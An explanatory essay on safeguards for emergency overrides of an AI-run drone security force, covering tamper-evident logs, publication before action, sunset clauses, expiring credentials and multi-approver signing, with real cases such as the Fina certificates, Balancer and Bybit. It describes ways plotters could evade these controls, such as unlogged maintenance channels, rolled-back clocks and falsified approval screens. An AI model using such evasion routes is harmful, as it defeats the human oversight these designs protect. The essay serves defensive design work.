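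The second case went less well. Millions of devices use 1.1.1.1, an address run by the internet company Cloudflare, to look up other addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for it without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its own systems, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes of issuing them. The other seven stayed valid for about nine days to more than three months.

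Throughout this time, anyone could have found the certificates in the public logs. The first public report that Cloudflare lists appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare received two private reports over the next two days and misjudged both. It began investigating on 3 September, after its staff saw a report on a public mailing list. The same day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) gave details of three certificates that were still valid, and Fina had revoked them by the next morning. Other people then searched the logs and found more suspicious certificates from Fina, including one for an address belonging to Oracle.

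Cloudflare was well placed to notice the problem earlier, since it operates public logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. But its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. It also had too many legitimate certificates for its staff to check every alert by hand, and it had left alerts off for some domains because of the false alarms. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky because an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against some of the programs that look up addresses through 1.1.1.1. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of these programs do not.

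Both cases seem to have resulted from careless testing, and the companies themselves had logged the certificates that exposed it. Nobody knows how many other improper certificates in the logs have gone unnoticed. These cases are therefore better evidence that public logs help catch mistakes than that they help catch conspiracies.

An override log would at least be much shorter, so people could read all of it. The clinics in Australia mostly failed to read their own logs, so someone outside the force should have a duty to read each entry. Valsorda considers the design of the entry the most important part of such a system, because readers must be able to pick out the entries that concern them. If every override entry gave the place, the unit and the type of action in fixed fields, a lawyer whose client had disappeared in a district could search for arrests there.

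### Missing entries and false reasons

A Merkle tree protects false log entries as well as true ones. If the override holder writes "shots reported at the north gate" when nobody has fired a shot, the log will preserve that entry. This is still of some use, because the override holder can't change the story unnoticed once a reviewer starts to check it.

Unlogged actions are a bigger problem. If an officer can command the drones through a maintenance channel that bypasses the log, the log will show no sign of it and every proof will remain valid. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches real events. Witnesses can't detect the omission, because they check only that earlier entries haven't been changed or removed.

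The operator can also destroy the log. Crosby and Wallach thought preventing this was impractical while the operator has custody of the records. The destruction would be obvious to anyone who held a signed root, but a root is only a fingerprint of the log, and the entries cannot be recovered from it. Several outsiders should therefore keep full copies.

### Publishing before acting

A partial remedy for missing entries is to make publication a condition of the action. For the security force, it could work like this:

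1. The override holder signs a request that names one order, the reason and the time.
2. The log operator adds the request to the tree and signs the new root.
3. The witnesses check the consistency proof and add their signatures.
4. The operator sends the drones the order, the inclusion proof and the signed root.
5. Each drone checks the proof and the signatures against keys stored on board. It acts only if everything matches.

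The extra delay can be short. In Valsorda's service, collecting the witnesses' signatures takes less than a second, and the user's computer can do the final check without contacting the log again. But if an enemy jams the network, the override holder cannot reach the log or the witnesses, and the override stops working when the force may need it most. The force could keep a log and several witnesses at each base, connected by cable, but then the base commander might control them all.

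The drones should require proof that the entry is in the log. Certificate Transparency has mostly relied on something weaker, a signed receipt in which the log operator promises to add the certificate within a fixed time. Laurie and colleagues calculate that someone could use an improper certificate for up to twice that time before auditors could see it. With a limit of 24 hours, the delay could be two days, and a coup could be over by then.

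Software developers already use the stricter rule. When a programmer downloads a package for the Go language, the standard tool first checks an inclusion proof, according to Valsorda. Website certificates may soon follow the same rule. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a new type of certificate that an authority cannot issue without including it in a public tree. In the current draft standard, IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), the certificate consists of an inclusion proof and a set of signatures, some from outside parties. When Google announced the plan in February 2026, it was testing the design with an ordinary certificate as a backup for each connection and expected the first public use in early 2027.

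Möller lists break-glass emergency access as an example application of Sigsum, a public logging system. Sigsum's designers assume that the attacker controls the signer's secret key, the log and a few of the witnesses. This assumption is sensible for a security force, where the override holder may well have power over whoever runs the log.

The rule is part of the drones' software, so anyone who can replace that software can remove it. Publication also doesn't block an abusive order, and it may not deter a plotter who expects to be in power that same day. It helps only if someone who can intervene, such as a judge or the officers of another unit, reads the warning in time. For orders that are not urgent, the drones could wait an hour after publication to give those people time to act.

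### Secret operations

Some overrides, such as an order to free hostages, would fail if the public could read them in the log, because the kidnappers could read them too. The override holder can instead publish a sealed commitment, which is a hash of the order together with a long random number. The random number prevents the kidnappers from hashing a list of likely orders and looking for a match. After the operation, the override holder reveals the order and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the published hash.

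Frankle and colleagues designed a system of this kind for electronic surveillance in the United States, where judges often seal the orders that let investigators demand data from technology companies. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 such requests from American law enforcement agencies. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget about many sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent.

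In the proposed system, judges, investigators and companies publish commitments to what they have done, along with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An investigator could prove that a request to a company follows from a judge's order while keeping both documents secret. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures to keep an eavesdropping scheme running for about a year. Under their system, a forged order would have had no matching commitment from a court. The courts could also jointly calculate totals, such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times, without disclosing any single case.

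Tests showed that the cryptography could scale to the roughly 900 federal judges. No court had tried it, however, and MIT News reported at the time that the researchers were still exploring whether particular judges might help them develop a prototype.

The public can see from a sealed commitment that an override has happened, and when. Even without further details, a new entry at three in the morning could alert the kidnappers. The force could publish a dummy commitment every hour to hide the real ones, but then the public could no longer count the overrides.

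The override holder might also never open the seal, or might claim to have lost the order. Valsorda's service has a similar weakness because its log holds only hashes of the keys, so others can't tell whether an operator has lost an original key or is hiding it. His service therefore stores the original before it publishes the hash. A security force could go further and have the drones refuse a sealed override until a court confirms that it holds a readable copy, along with the date on which it will open the seal. The court would not have to approve the order, so a clerk or a computer could send the confirmation within seconds.

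## Time limits and sunset clauses

A sunset clause gives an emergency override an end date. Without one, an official who takes direct control of the security force during a riot on Monday may still have that control on Friday, when the streets are quiet. A log would record that the official used the override, but it wouldn't end the official's control.

Under a sunset clause, an emergency power lapses by default unless its supporters find a majority to renew it, so a deadlock in parliament ends the power. Under an ordinary law, deadlock leaves the power in place, because its opponents need a majority to repeal it. A sunset clause adds no delay in an emergency, since the override works at full speed until the deadline.

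Most of the evidence comes from emergency laws, which run for weeks or years. Computers can enforce much shorter periods.

### Credentials that stop working

When an engineer has to repair a bank's customer database, the bank can give her a temporary credential, a small digital file that works only for that job. This is safer than giving her a permanent master password.

1. A server checks who she is and why she is asking. It then signs a file containing her name, what she may do and the time at which her permission ends.
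2. Her computer sends the file to the database along with her commands.
3. The database checks the signature and compares the end time with its own clock.
4. After the end time, the database refuses her commands, and she has to ask for a new file.

A credential with an end time can last for a few minutes or a few hours. A thief who copies it can't use it for long, and nobody has to remember to revoke it. To cancel a permanent password, the issuer must send a message to every machine that accepts it. A drone out of radio contact would miss that message, but it would still reject a credential whose end time had passed.

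An attacker who can turn back a drone's clock can keep using an expired credential. Drones that get the time from satellite signals are vulnerable because an attacker can fake those signals. As a partial defence, each drone could remember the latest time it has seen and reject any earlier one. Engineers can also defeat the limit for convenience by writing a program that requests a new credential whenever the old one expires. The holder might also use her hour to create a second account with no end date. An override credential for the security force should therefore not let its holder issue credentials, change the drones' software or set their clocks.

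The designers also need to decide what a drone does if the credential expires during a rescue. It could finish bringing the injured person to safety but accept no new orders.

### The choices in a sunset clause

The most visible choice is how long the override lasts. If the period is too short, the power ends before the emergency does, and if it is too long, the override holder keeps a power that is no longer needed. An hour might be enough to clear one building, while responding to a flood could take weeks.

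The clause also has to name who can renew the power. If the override holder can renew it alone, the deadline does little to limit the power. Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, describes a temporary Israeli rule that let security guards take their work guns home. The public security minister could extend the rule without asking parliament, and ministers had kept it in force for five years. A campaigner complained that nobody had collected data on its effects.

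If a parliament decides whether to renew the powers, the clause should specify the majority required. A majority of all members is harder to reach than a majority of those present, because every absent member counts against renewal.

A cap on total duration ends the power no matter how many people want to keep it. But the cap does little if the override holder can declare the same emergency again the next day. The clause could require a gap between declarations or limit the total days of override over a longer period, such as 30 days in any 365. A second real emergency might occur during the gap, so an outside body should be able to approve an exception.

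Finally, the clause should specify how to handle the lasting effects of actions taken under the power. When the security force's override ends, the force may still hold people it arrested without the AI systems' agreement, as well as footage of their homes. The drafters could require the force to release those people unless a court orders otherwise, and to delete the footage. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) recommends that drafters look for such gaps beforehand and write transitional rules to cover them.

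Some effects of a temporary measure cannot be undone when it expires. The legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov gave Kotler Hadari the example of a two-month law that punishes thieves by cutting off a hand, which they would not get back when the law ended. Similarly, a one-hour override is long enough for plotters to arrest the members of a parliament. The time limit would still hinder the plotters, who would need the force to obey them for much longer than an hour, unless they also controlled the override's renewal.

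### How long a renewable power lasts

A simple formula shows how much depends on renewal. Let each period last T days, and let r be the probability that someone renews the power at the end of a period. The first period always happens. A second follows with probability r, a third with probability r × r, and so on. The average number of periods is therefore

S = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

Everything after the first term is r times the whole series, so S = 1 + rS, which gives S = 1/(1 − r). The average total duration is therefore T/(1 − r), shown in days in the table.

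| Chance of renewal each time | 15-day periods | 30-day periods | 60-day periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

A 30-day emergency power with a 90% chance of renewal at each expiry lasts 300 days on average. Halving the period to 15 days would cut the average to 150 days if the chance of renewal stayed the same. Keeping the 30-day period but lowering the chance of renewal to 50% would cut the average to 60 days, and the override holder would still have the full 30 days to deal with a crisis.

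Shorter periods probably help even less than the table suggests, because the situation changes less in 15 days than in 30, which makes each renewal easier to justify. If two 15-day renewals together are as likely as one 30-day renewal (0.9), each has a probability of √0.9, or about 0.949. The average duration is then 15/0.0513, or about 292 days. This is only eight days shorter than with 30-day periods, so the renewal rule matters more than the length of the period.

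An average also doesn't show how often the power lasts much longer. At r = 0.9, the power has a 28% chance of continuing beyond 360 days, compared with about 1 in 4,000 at r = 0.5. A cap of three 30-day periods prevents the power from lasting more than 90 days and lowers the average at r = 0.9 to 30 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 81 days.

The formula assumes that r stays constant. It could fall as a crisis fades, or stay close to 1 as long as one party controls both the government and the parliament that votes on renewal.

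### Renewal debates in practice

A renewal vote is supposed to make legislators look at how the government has used a power. Molloy and his co-authors found that these reviews were often superficial. When the House of Lords debated in 2003 whether to renew the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, four lords spoke, including the minister asking for the renewal. Only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate, in 2006, on renewing control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. A Commons committee later spent 32 minutes on whether to renew the law that replaced control orders for another five years.

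The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a more elaborate sunset clause. Parliament took about four days to pass the Act, which included a power to detain people who might be infectious. The Act was due to expire after two years, but ministers could use regulations to make any provision expire earlier or later. Every six months, members of parliament also voted on a motion that the temporary provisions "should not yet expire". If they rejected it, ministers had to end those provisions within 21 days.

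The first of these debates lasted about an hour and a half. A single motion covered all the temporary provisions, so members could not vote against the detention power without voting against the rest. The government published a report every two months, but according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, the reports contained little detail and did not cover how the powers had affected people's rights.

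Even so, most of the remaining temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022, and ministers in London extended only a few, for six months. The pandemic had eased by then, and the government no longer wanted most of the powers. That is a good outcome, but it doesn't show that the reviews would have stopped a government that wanted to keep its powers.

Unclear drafting was another weakness. Some Canadian anti-terrorism powers were due to end "at the end of the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after December 31, 2006", a date that few citizens could work out. Molloy and colleagues prefer the wording of a Scottish pandemic law, one part of which "expires on 30 September 2020". They also advise specifying who will review the power, when, and what questions the review should answer. An independent reviewer may suit sensitive powers because the agency using a power has an interest in reporting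 that it works.

For a security force, the review could start from the tamper-evident log. Before voting on a renewal, members of parliament could receive every entry since the last vote, with the reason given and what the drones then did. They should get this material days before the vote. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, sometimes first see the data on the morning of the debate.

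### How often temporary powers end

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, studied temporary laws across the history of Israel's Knesset and found that most had expired, although many critics assume that such laws hardly ever do. Their share of all laws had also risen, from 3.49% in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth.

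His sample covered all kinds of subjects, however. Israel's temporary laws have included hunting permits to reduce the number of crows, and few people will object when those expire. Security powers seem to last longer. A comparative study by the political scientist John Finn, which Molloy and his co-authors cite, concluded that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. Sixteen sections of the US Patriot Act were due to end in 2005, but Congress renewed the Act several times after little evaluation. The Canadian powers did lapse after the House of Commons voted against renewal in 2007, but Parliament brought them back six years later.

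Israel's general state of emergency has been in force since 1948 and lets the government issue regulations that override laws. The Knesset now usually renews it once a year. In December 2024 the vote was 29 to 7, with two abstentions and the other 82 members absent, according to JNS's *Israel’s state of emergency extended for a year*. If the rules had required a majority of all 120 members, renewal would have needed 61 votes. More supporters would presumably have turned up, but they would at least have had to take part in the decision.

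The previous renewal had been for only six months, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset votes to extend state of emergency for another year*, but the emergency still continued. One reason emergencies persist, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), is that other legal provisions may depend on the declaration. Letting it lapse could then disrupt ordinary government. The security force would have the same problem if its managers made routine work, such as night patrols, depend on the override.

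A government may also renew emergency powers as a precaution. Israel has a separate emergency regime for protecting civilians on the home front. Eichner (2026) reported in *‘High likelihood of attack’* that in October 2026 Defence Minister Israel Katz sought to extend it until a week after the coming election, although no restrictions were in force. Keeping the power ready made sense if an attack really was likely, but a government can nearly always claim that some threat is likely, and outsiders can rarely check.

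### Why renewal is easier than approval

*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how people react to an existing power. The researchers asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis whether to let the security service use physical force in interrogations of terrorism suspects. Some read that the policy was new, and others read that it had been in effect for between six months and five years. The researchers had invented the policy and gave no information on whether it had worked.

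Approval was 59.2% among people who thought the policy was new and 74.8% among those who thought it already existed. Whether it had existed for six months or five years made no significant difference, which suggests that a policy gains most of this advantage when it is first approved.

The gap is almost 16 percentage points. If a new power needs half the votes, a renewal would need about two-thirds to be as hard to pass. Motsenok and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring a larger majority for renewals. However, their participants were members of the public judging one policy in one country, and legislators, who have party leaders to obey, may behave differently.

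Another of their experiments offered people a list of options, from rejection through three temporary periods to permanent approval. About 44% chose a temporary period, compared with 17.5% who chose permanent approval, and most of those who chose a temporary period picked the shortest. When the list started at six months, 12.6% of participants chose one year, compared with 32.5% when it started at one year. People seemed to want the mildest option on offer, whatever its length, so whoever writes the list can considerably influence the length chosen.

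An end date can make a dangerous power easier to pass. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that some Knesset members had said they would support a law as a temporary measure but oppose a permanent version. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit's *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (2019) found that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. The clause may not fully explain the difference, since governments may also attach it to urgent bills that would have passed anyway.

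If emergency powers are easy to approve and then easy to renew, more of them could remain in force than if sunset clauses did not exist. Molloy's *Approach with Caution* (2021) warns that without effective review, the clauses can help make emergency powers normal. The designers of a security force should ask whether they would accept its override if it never expired. If not, they should narrow what the override can do instead of relying on the expiry date.

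### Sunset laws in American states

American states have used sunset clauses since 1976, mostly to make government agencies justify their existence. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws that year. Jones and Quandt (2025) compared about 60 years of data from the states. According to a summary by the Archbridge Institute, states that adopted sunset laws had real GDP per person about 27% higher, or roughly $9,000, within ten years.

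An effect of that size is hard to believe, and it shrank meaningfully when Jones and Quandt left out states without a good match for comparison. Some groups of states had negative results. More importantly, they measured economic output and did not examine whether officials abused their powers less, and a state can grow richer even if its governor keeps an emergency power for years.

The gains from sunset reviews came mainly in the early rounds, and Quandt suggests that agencies then learned how to survive a review. Molloy and his co-authors cite a survey in which 12 states had given up their sunset reviews, partly because of the cost and the lobbying. A security force that faced the same review every month would also learn what to write. Reviewers could make this harder by investigating a few overrides in depth each time and not announcing which ones.

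### Two limits that a president could not extend

In two recent American cases, a power had a fixed time limit that only Congress could extend. This is much stricter than the rule for a national emergency, which a president can renew alone every year, and less open to dispute than the 60-day limit on unauthorised military action.

On 11 August 2025, President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington and took control of the city's police. He used a section of the Home Rule Act, the 1973 law that gave the city its own elected government. That section lets a president direct the police for federal purposes for 48 hours, or for up to 30 days after notifying the relevant committees in Congress. Congress did not vote to extend the period, and the president's control ended on 10 September.

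Much of the operation continued, with National Guard troops and federal agents staying in the city under other legal powers. On 2 September, Mayor Muriel Bowser had ordered the city to keep coordinating with federal forces, with no end date. A few days after the limit took effect, Trump threatened to declare another emergency because Bowser had said the police would not help with immigration enforcement. The Home Rule Act sets no waiting period between emergencies.

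The limit still ended the president's power to give orders to the city's police, without anyone having to win a lawsuit or a vote against him. It could not remove the soldiers, because it did not apply to them.

The second case began on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency law. He replaced them with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff*. The new tariff began on 24 February. Section 122 allows tariffs of up to 15% for at most 150 days unless Congress extends them, and Congress did not, according to Z2Data's *How the Termination of Section 122 Tariffs Impacts Your Supply Chain*. The tariff expired on 24 July.

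The administration had prepared for that date. On 12 March, little more than two weeks after the tariff began, the US Trade Representative opened 60 investigations under Section 301 of the same Act into whether other economies were failing to ban goods made with forced labour. On 23 July, USTR (2026) announced that all 60 economies had failed to ban such goods and would face tariffs, mostly of 10% or 12.5%. These took effect at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, immediately after the old tariff ended, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs*. The 60 economies supply about 99.4% of American imports, although many goods are exempt.

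The expiry therefore changed little for many importers, but it did force the government to use a slower power that required more justification. The Trade Representative had to hold hearings, read more than 2,100 public comments and state a finding that importers could challenge in court. Akerman reports that two groups of importers sued on the day the new tariffs began. Section 301 tariffs also expire automatically after four years, unless an American industry that benefits from them requests in writing that they continue.

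The time limit gave relief to more people than the courts had. On 7 May, the Court of International Trade ruled that the Section 122 tariff exceeded the president's authority, but it granted relief only to the three plaintiffs. Everyone else kept paying until the tariff expired.

Both presidential powers ended on time, but in both cases the government used other means to continue much of what it had been doing. A limit on the security force's override should therefore apply to the activity, whatever legal power the override holder cites. Each drone could count the hours in which it acts on people without the AI systems' agreement, and stop after 72 hours in any 90 days. The count would continue if the override holder switched from an anti-riot law to an anti-terrorism law. The limit would not cover a second force made up of ordinary soldiers, just as the Washington limit did not cover the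 National Guard.

### When the power to stop something expires

Expiry can also cause harm, as it did in a theft from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as software on several blockchain networks. Its users put their money into shared pools that other people trade against. Balancer's developers had built in an override that let them pause a pool in an emergency, but for older pools it worked only for a limited time after launch. Such limits are reasonable because, as Elem and Talmon explain, an override gives attackers another target and requires users to trust whoever holds it, which many of them chose a blockchain to avoid.

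On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in Balancer's software. The tiny errors accumulated over many trades until the attackers could withdraw far more than they were owed. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the losses at more than $100 million across nine networks, while other estimates exceed $120 million.

Rekt's *Balancer* reports that an automatic monitoring system triggered the emergency controls within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every newer "v6" pool Balancer could pause was frozen a minute later. Those pools avoided heavy losses. The older "v5" pools had the same flaw, but their pause windows had expired, and ForkLog reports that they suffered most of the damage. FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025) quotes a statement from Balancer that many pools were "outside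 the pause window" because they had been running for several years.

The operators of Berachain, one of the networks, went further and halted the whole network. That stopped the attack there, but it also blocked users who had nothing to do with Balancer. Once a narrow override expires, the only remaining override may be much broader.

Nobody knows how many abuses the expired windows prevented, so the losses alone don't prove that the limit was a mistake. But they do show that years without trouble are a poor reason to give up an emergency stop. Balancer had passed several audits, and the old pools had worked for years. Elem and Talmon studied 705 attacks on blockchain systems and found that rare catastrophes accounted for a disproportionate share of the losses. Because such events are rare, even an unsafe system is likely to have a long quiet period before one.

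A power to stop a machine needs a different time limit from a power to make it act. If an override to use force expires too early, the security force returns to the normal rules, under which its AI systems can still approve a lawful order. If the emergency stop expires, nobody can halt drones that have malfunctioned or that an attacker controls. Plotters could misuse the stop too, so it should pass to new holders regularly, but it should last as long as the drones do.

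Balancer could have closed each pool to new money before its pause window ended and asked users to move to a newer one. The security force could follow the same rule by giving each drone its own end date for the emergency stop. If nobody had renewed the stop by then, the drone would land and stay grounded.

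## Requiring several independent approvers

Under an approval threshold, or k-of-n rule, an override can't begin until at least k of the n named approvers have consented. A time limit ends an override but doesn't prevent its first use.

Requiring several approvers causes delay, because somebody has to find them and wait for their answers. The rule helps only if the approvers check what they approve and don't all make the same mistake, and the evidence on both points is discouraging.

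### The arithmetic of a 3-of-5 rule

Suppose that the override for the security force needs three of five approvers. Each would back an abusive request with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so exactly three approve with probability 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95². Adding the chances of four and five approvals gives

P(abuse) = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

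An abusive request therefore passes 0.12% of the time, or about 1 time in 860. A single approver would let through 1 in 20.

Now suppose that the override holder has a 90% chance of reaching each approver within the hour, and that those who answer always back a genuine request. Using 0.9 instead of 0.05 in the same formula gives a 99.1% chance that a genuine request is approved in that time, compared with 90% for a single approver. On these assumptions, the 3-of-5 rule is safer and more reliable than asking one person.

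| Approvals needed out of five | Abusive request passes | Genuine request succeeds within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

Approvers also mistakenly refuse genuine requests. If each wrongly refuses 5% of them, a genuine request succeeds 97.6% of the time under the 3-of-5 rule. Speed matters more than these mistakes. If the force needs an answer within five minutes, and each approver has only a 50% chance of answering that fast, a genuine request succeeds half the time. Naming nine approvers and still requiring three would raise that to 91%, but it would also give a plotter more people to try. An abusive request would then pass 0.84% of the time, about seven times as often as with five approvers.

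Approvers who don't answer have to be counted as refusing. If the rule required only a majority of those who answer, the override holder could ask at three in the morning, when the only approver awake is a friend. The holder could exploit deputies in a similar way unless the rules name them in advance.

A plotter could also keep submitting new versions of an abusive request. If the approvers judged each version afresh, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded would be 11%. The log should therefore record refused requests as well as approved ones, and the approvers should not have to reconsider a request without new evidence.

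### How cryptography enforces the threshold

A written rule that three people must agree doesn't stop an officer who can command the drones without them. Cryptography can build the rule into the drones. The simplest way is to give each of the five approvers a secret key for signing orders. Every drone stores the five matching public keys, which can check signatures but not create them, and acts on an order only if at least three approvers have validly signed it. Cryptocurrency users call this a multi-signature, or multisig, arrangement.

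Secret sharing works differently, by splitting a single key into pieces. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, a computer hides the key on a curve. Suppose the key is the number 7. The computer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and uses them to form the curve y = 7 + 2x + x². Each of the five people gets one point on it:

| Person (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (y) | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

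The key is the height of the curve at x = 0. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three people can calculate the key. Persons 1, 2 and 3 calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Persons 3, 4 and 5 calculate 10 × 22 − 15 × 31 + 6 × 42 = 7. Two people can't do this because, for every possible key, some curve of this type passes through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

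When three people combine their shares, the complete key exists on one computer, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it and sign orders alone from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this because the key is never assembled. Each approver's device uses its share to make a partial signature on one particular order, and any three partial signatures on that order combine into a complete one. The devices can also create their shares jointly, so that no one has the whole key at the start.

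With a threshold signature, each drone stores only one public key and checks only one signature. But in many designs the signature does not show which approvers took part, so the log would have to record that separately. With only five approvers, separate keys are probably better because everyone can see who signed.

In either design, the signature must cover the full order, including the place, the units, a serial number and an end time. Otherwise the override holder could reuse Monday's approval on Friday. The list of approvers needs the same protection, since anyone who can replace the keys stored in the drones can choose their own approvers.

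### When five approvers fail together

The 0.12% figure depends on independence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one superior sways all five approvers, perhaps an interior minister who appoints them and can end their careers. An abusive request then passes if the minister sways them, or if the minister does not and at least three err anyway:

P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.0211

Abusive requests would then pass 2.1% of the time, about 18 times as often as before. A higher threshold would hardly help. If all five approvers had to agree, 2.0% of abusive requests would still pass, and two in five genuine requests would fail.

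This is a common-cause failure. Safety engineers often model it with a beta factor, the share of each component's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. If beta is only 0.1, so that a tenth of each approver's 5% risk comes from a shared cause, abuse passes about 0.58% of the time, five times the rate for independent approvers.

Limiting how many approvers one person can influence is more useful. The minister might appoint two of the five, for example, while the opposition, the judges and a human rights commission appoint one each. If the minister can sway only those two, the plotters still need at least one of the other three, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The overall risk falls to 0.02 × 0.143 + 0.98 × 0.00116, or about 0.4%.

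A shared cause can also block genuine requests by cutting off several approvers at once. If there is a 2% chance that an enemy jams the network and cuts off all five approvers, the chance that a genuine request fails rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. It would probably be higher during an attack.

Approvers can also all be misled by the same screen. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit during a routine transfer between two of its own wallets, according to Bybit (2025). The wallet required approval from at least three signers, as NCC Group explains. All the signers believed they were approving the routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

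Every signature in the Bybit attack was real, but the signers had all relied on the same wallet supplier to tell them what they were signing. A statement by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation blames the attack on the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers, which had compromised a computer belonging to one of the supplier's developers. Outside investigators found no flaw in the programs that count the signatures and no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

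According to Communications of the ACM, the signers did not check the full details on their separate signing devices. Doing so might have exposed the fraud, if the devices showed the details in a form people could understand. But separate devices do not always prevent theft. According to Elem and Talmon, attackers used compromised hardware wallets, the devices that hold signers' keys, to steal $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital in October 2024.

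If the security force's five approvers all read the same summary in the same app, whoever controls the app can get an override approved by falsifying the summary. The approvers should have devices from different suppliers, and each device should produce its description from the order the drones will receive, not from a summary sent with it. The approvers also need a separate source for the facts, such as a phone line to the emergency call centre, so that they don't have to take the override holder's word that someone is shooting at the north gate.

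### Whether the second person really checks

Hospitals have used second approvers for decades, and many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient gets it. In an independent check, the second nurse reaches a conclusion without knowing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse says something that can influence the second, such as "This is five milligrams, right?"

Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of them and an incomplete check or none for 6.5%. They did an independent check for only 36 doses, or 1.0%.

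For these doses, the study found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. The study shows that a hospital can get nearly everyone to follow a two-person rule without getting two separate judgments. The 36 independent checks were too few to judge whether independent checking is useful.

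The results were better where the rules let nurses decide whether to double-check. They double-checked about a quarter of those doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Perhaps nurses paid more attention to checks they had chosen to make. But the nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful or had more time, and an observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

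Other research is only slightly more encouraging. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the rule. No study looked at whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. At 6.4 minutes per check, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking, although the checking time and the error rates come from different hospitals.

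Weak checks mostly have mundane causes. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted mistakes, the typical participant did only one of the seven steps of a double-check.

Approving an armed operation is a rarer and more serious decision than giving a child medicine, so approvers would probably pay more attention than nurses do. But they would also know much less. A nurse has the drug and the patient in front of her, while an approver may have only a message from a commander who wants approval, which strongly primes the approver to agree.

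The design can reduce the priming by first showing each approver the raw material, such as the camera footage, the emergency calls and the AI systems' reasons for refusing. The approver would record a preliminary view before reading the commander's argument. No approver should see the others' votes before casting their own.

Testing is the only way to find out whether approvers would refuse 95% of abusive requests. The force could send them realistic fake requests with serial numbers that the drones reject. An approver who backs 5% of abusive requests has about a 5% chance of refusing 59 in a row, so an approver would have to refuse 59 fake requests in a row to show with reasonable confidence that they back fewer than 5%. At one test a month, that would take almost five years.

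### A two-person rule in European law

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The law requires two people to check separately, but they need not be independent of each other. The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows both to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Two officers at neighbouring desks could look at the same pair of photographs after the software has declared them a match. This would be close to the nurses' primed check.

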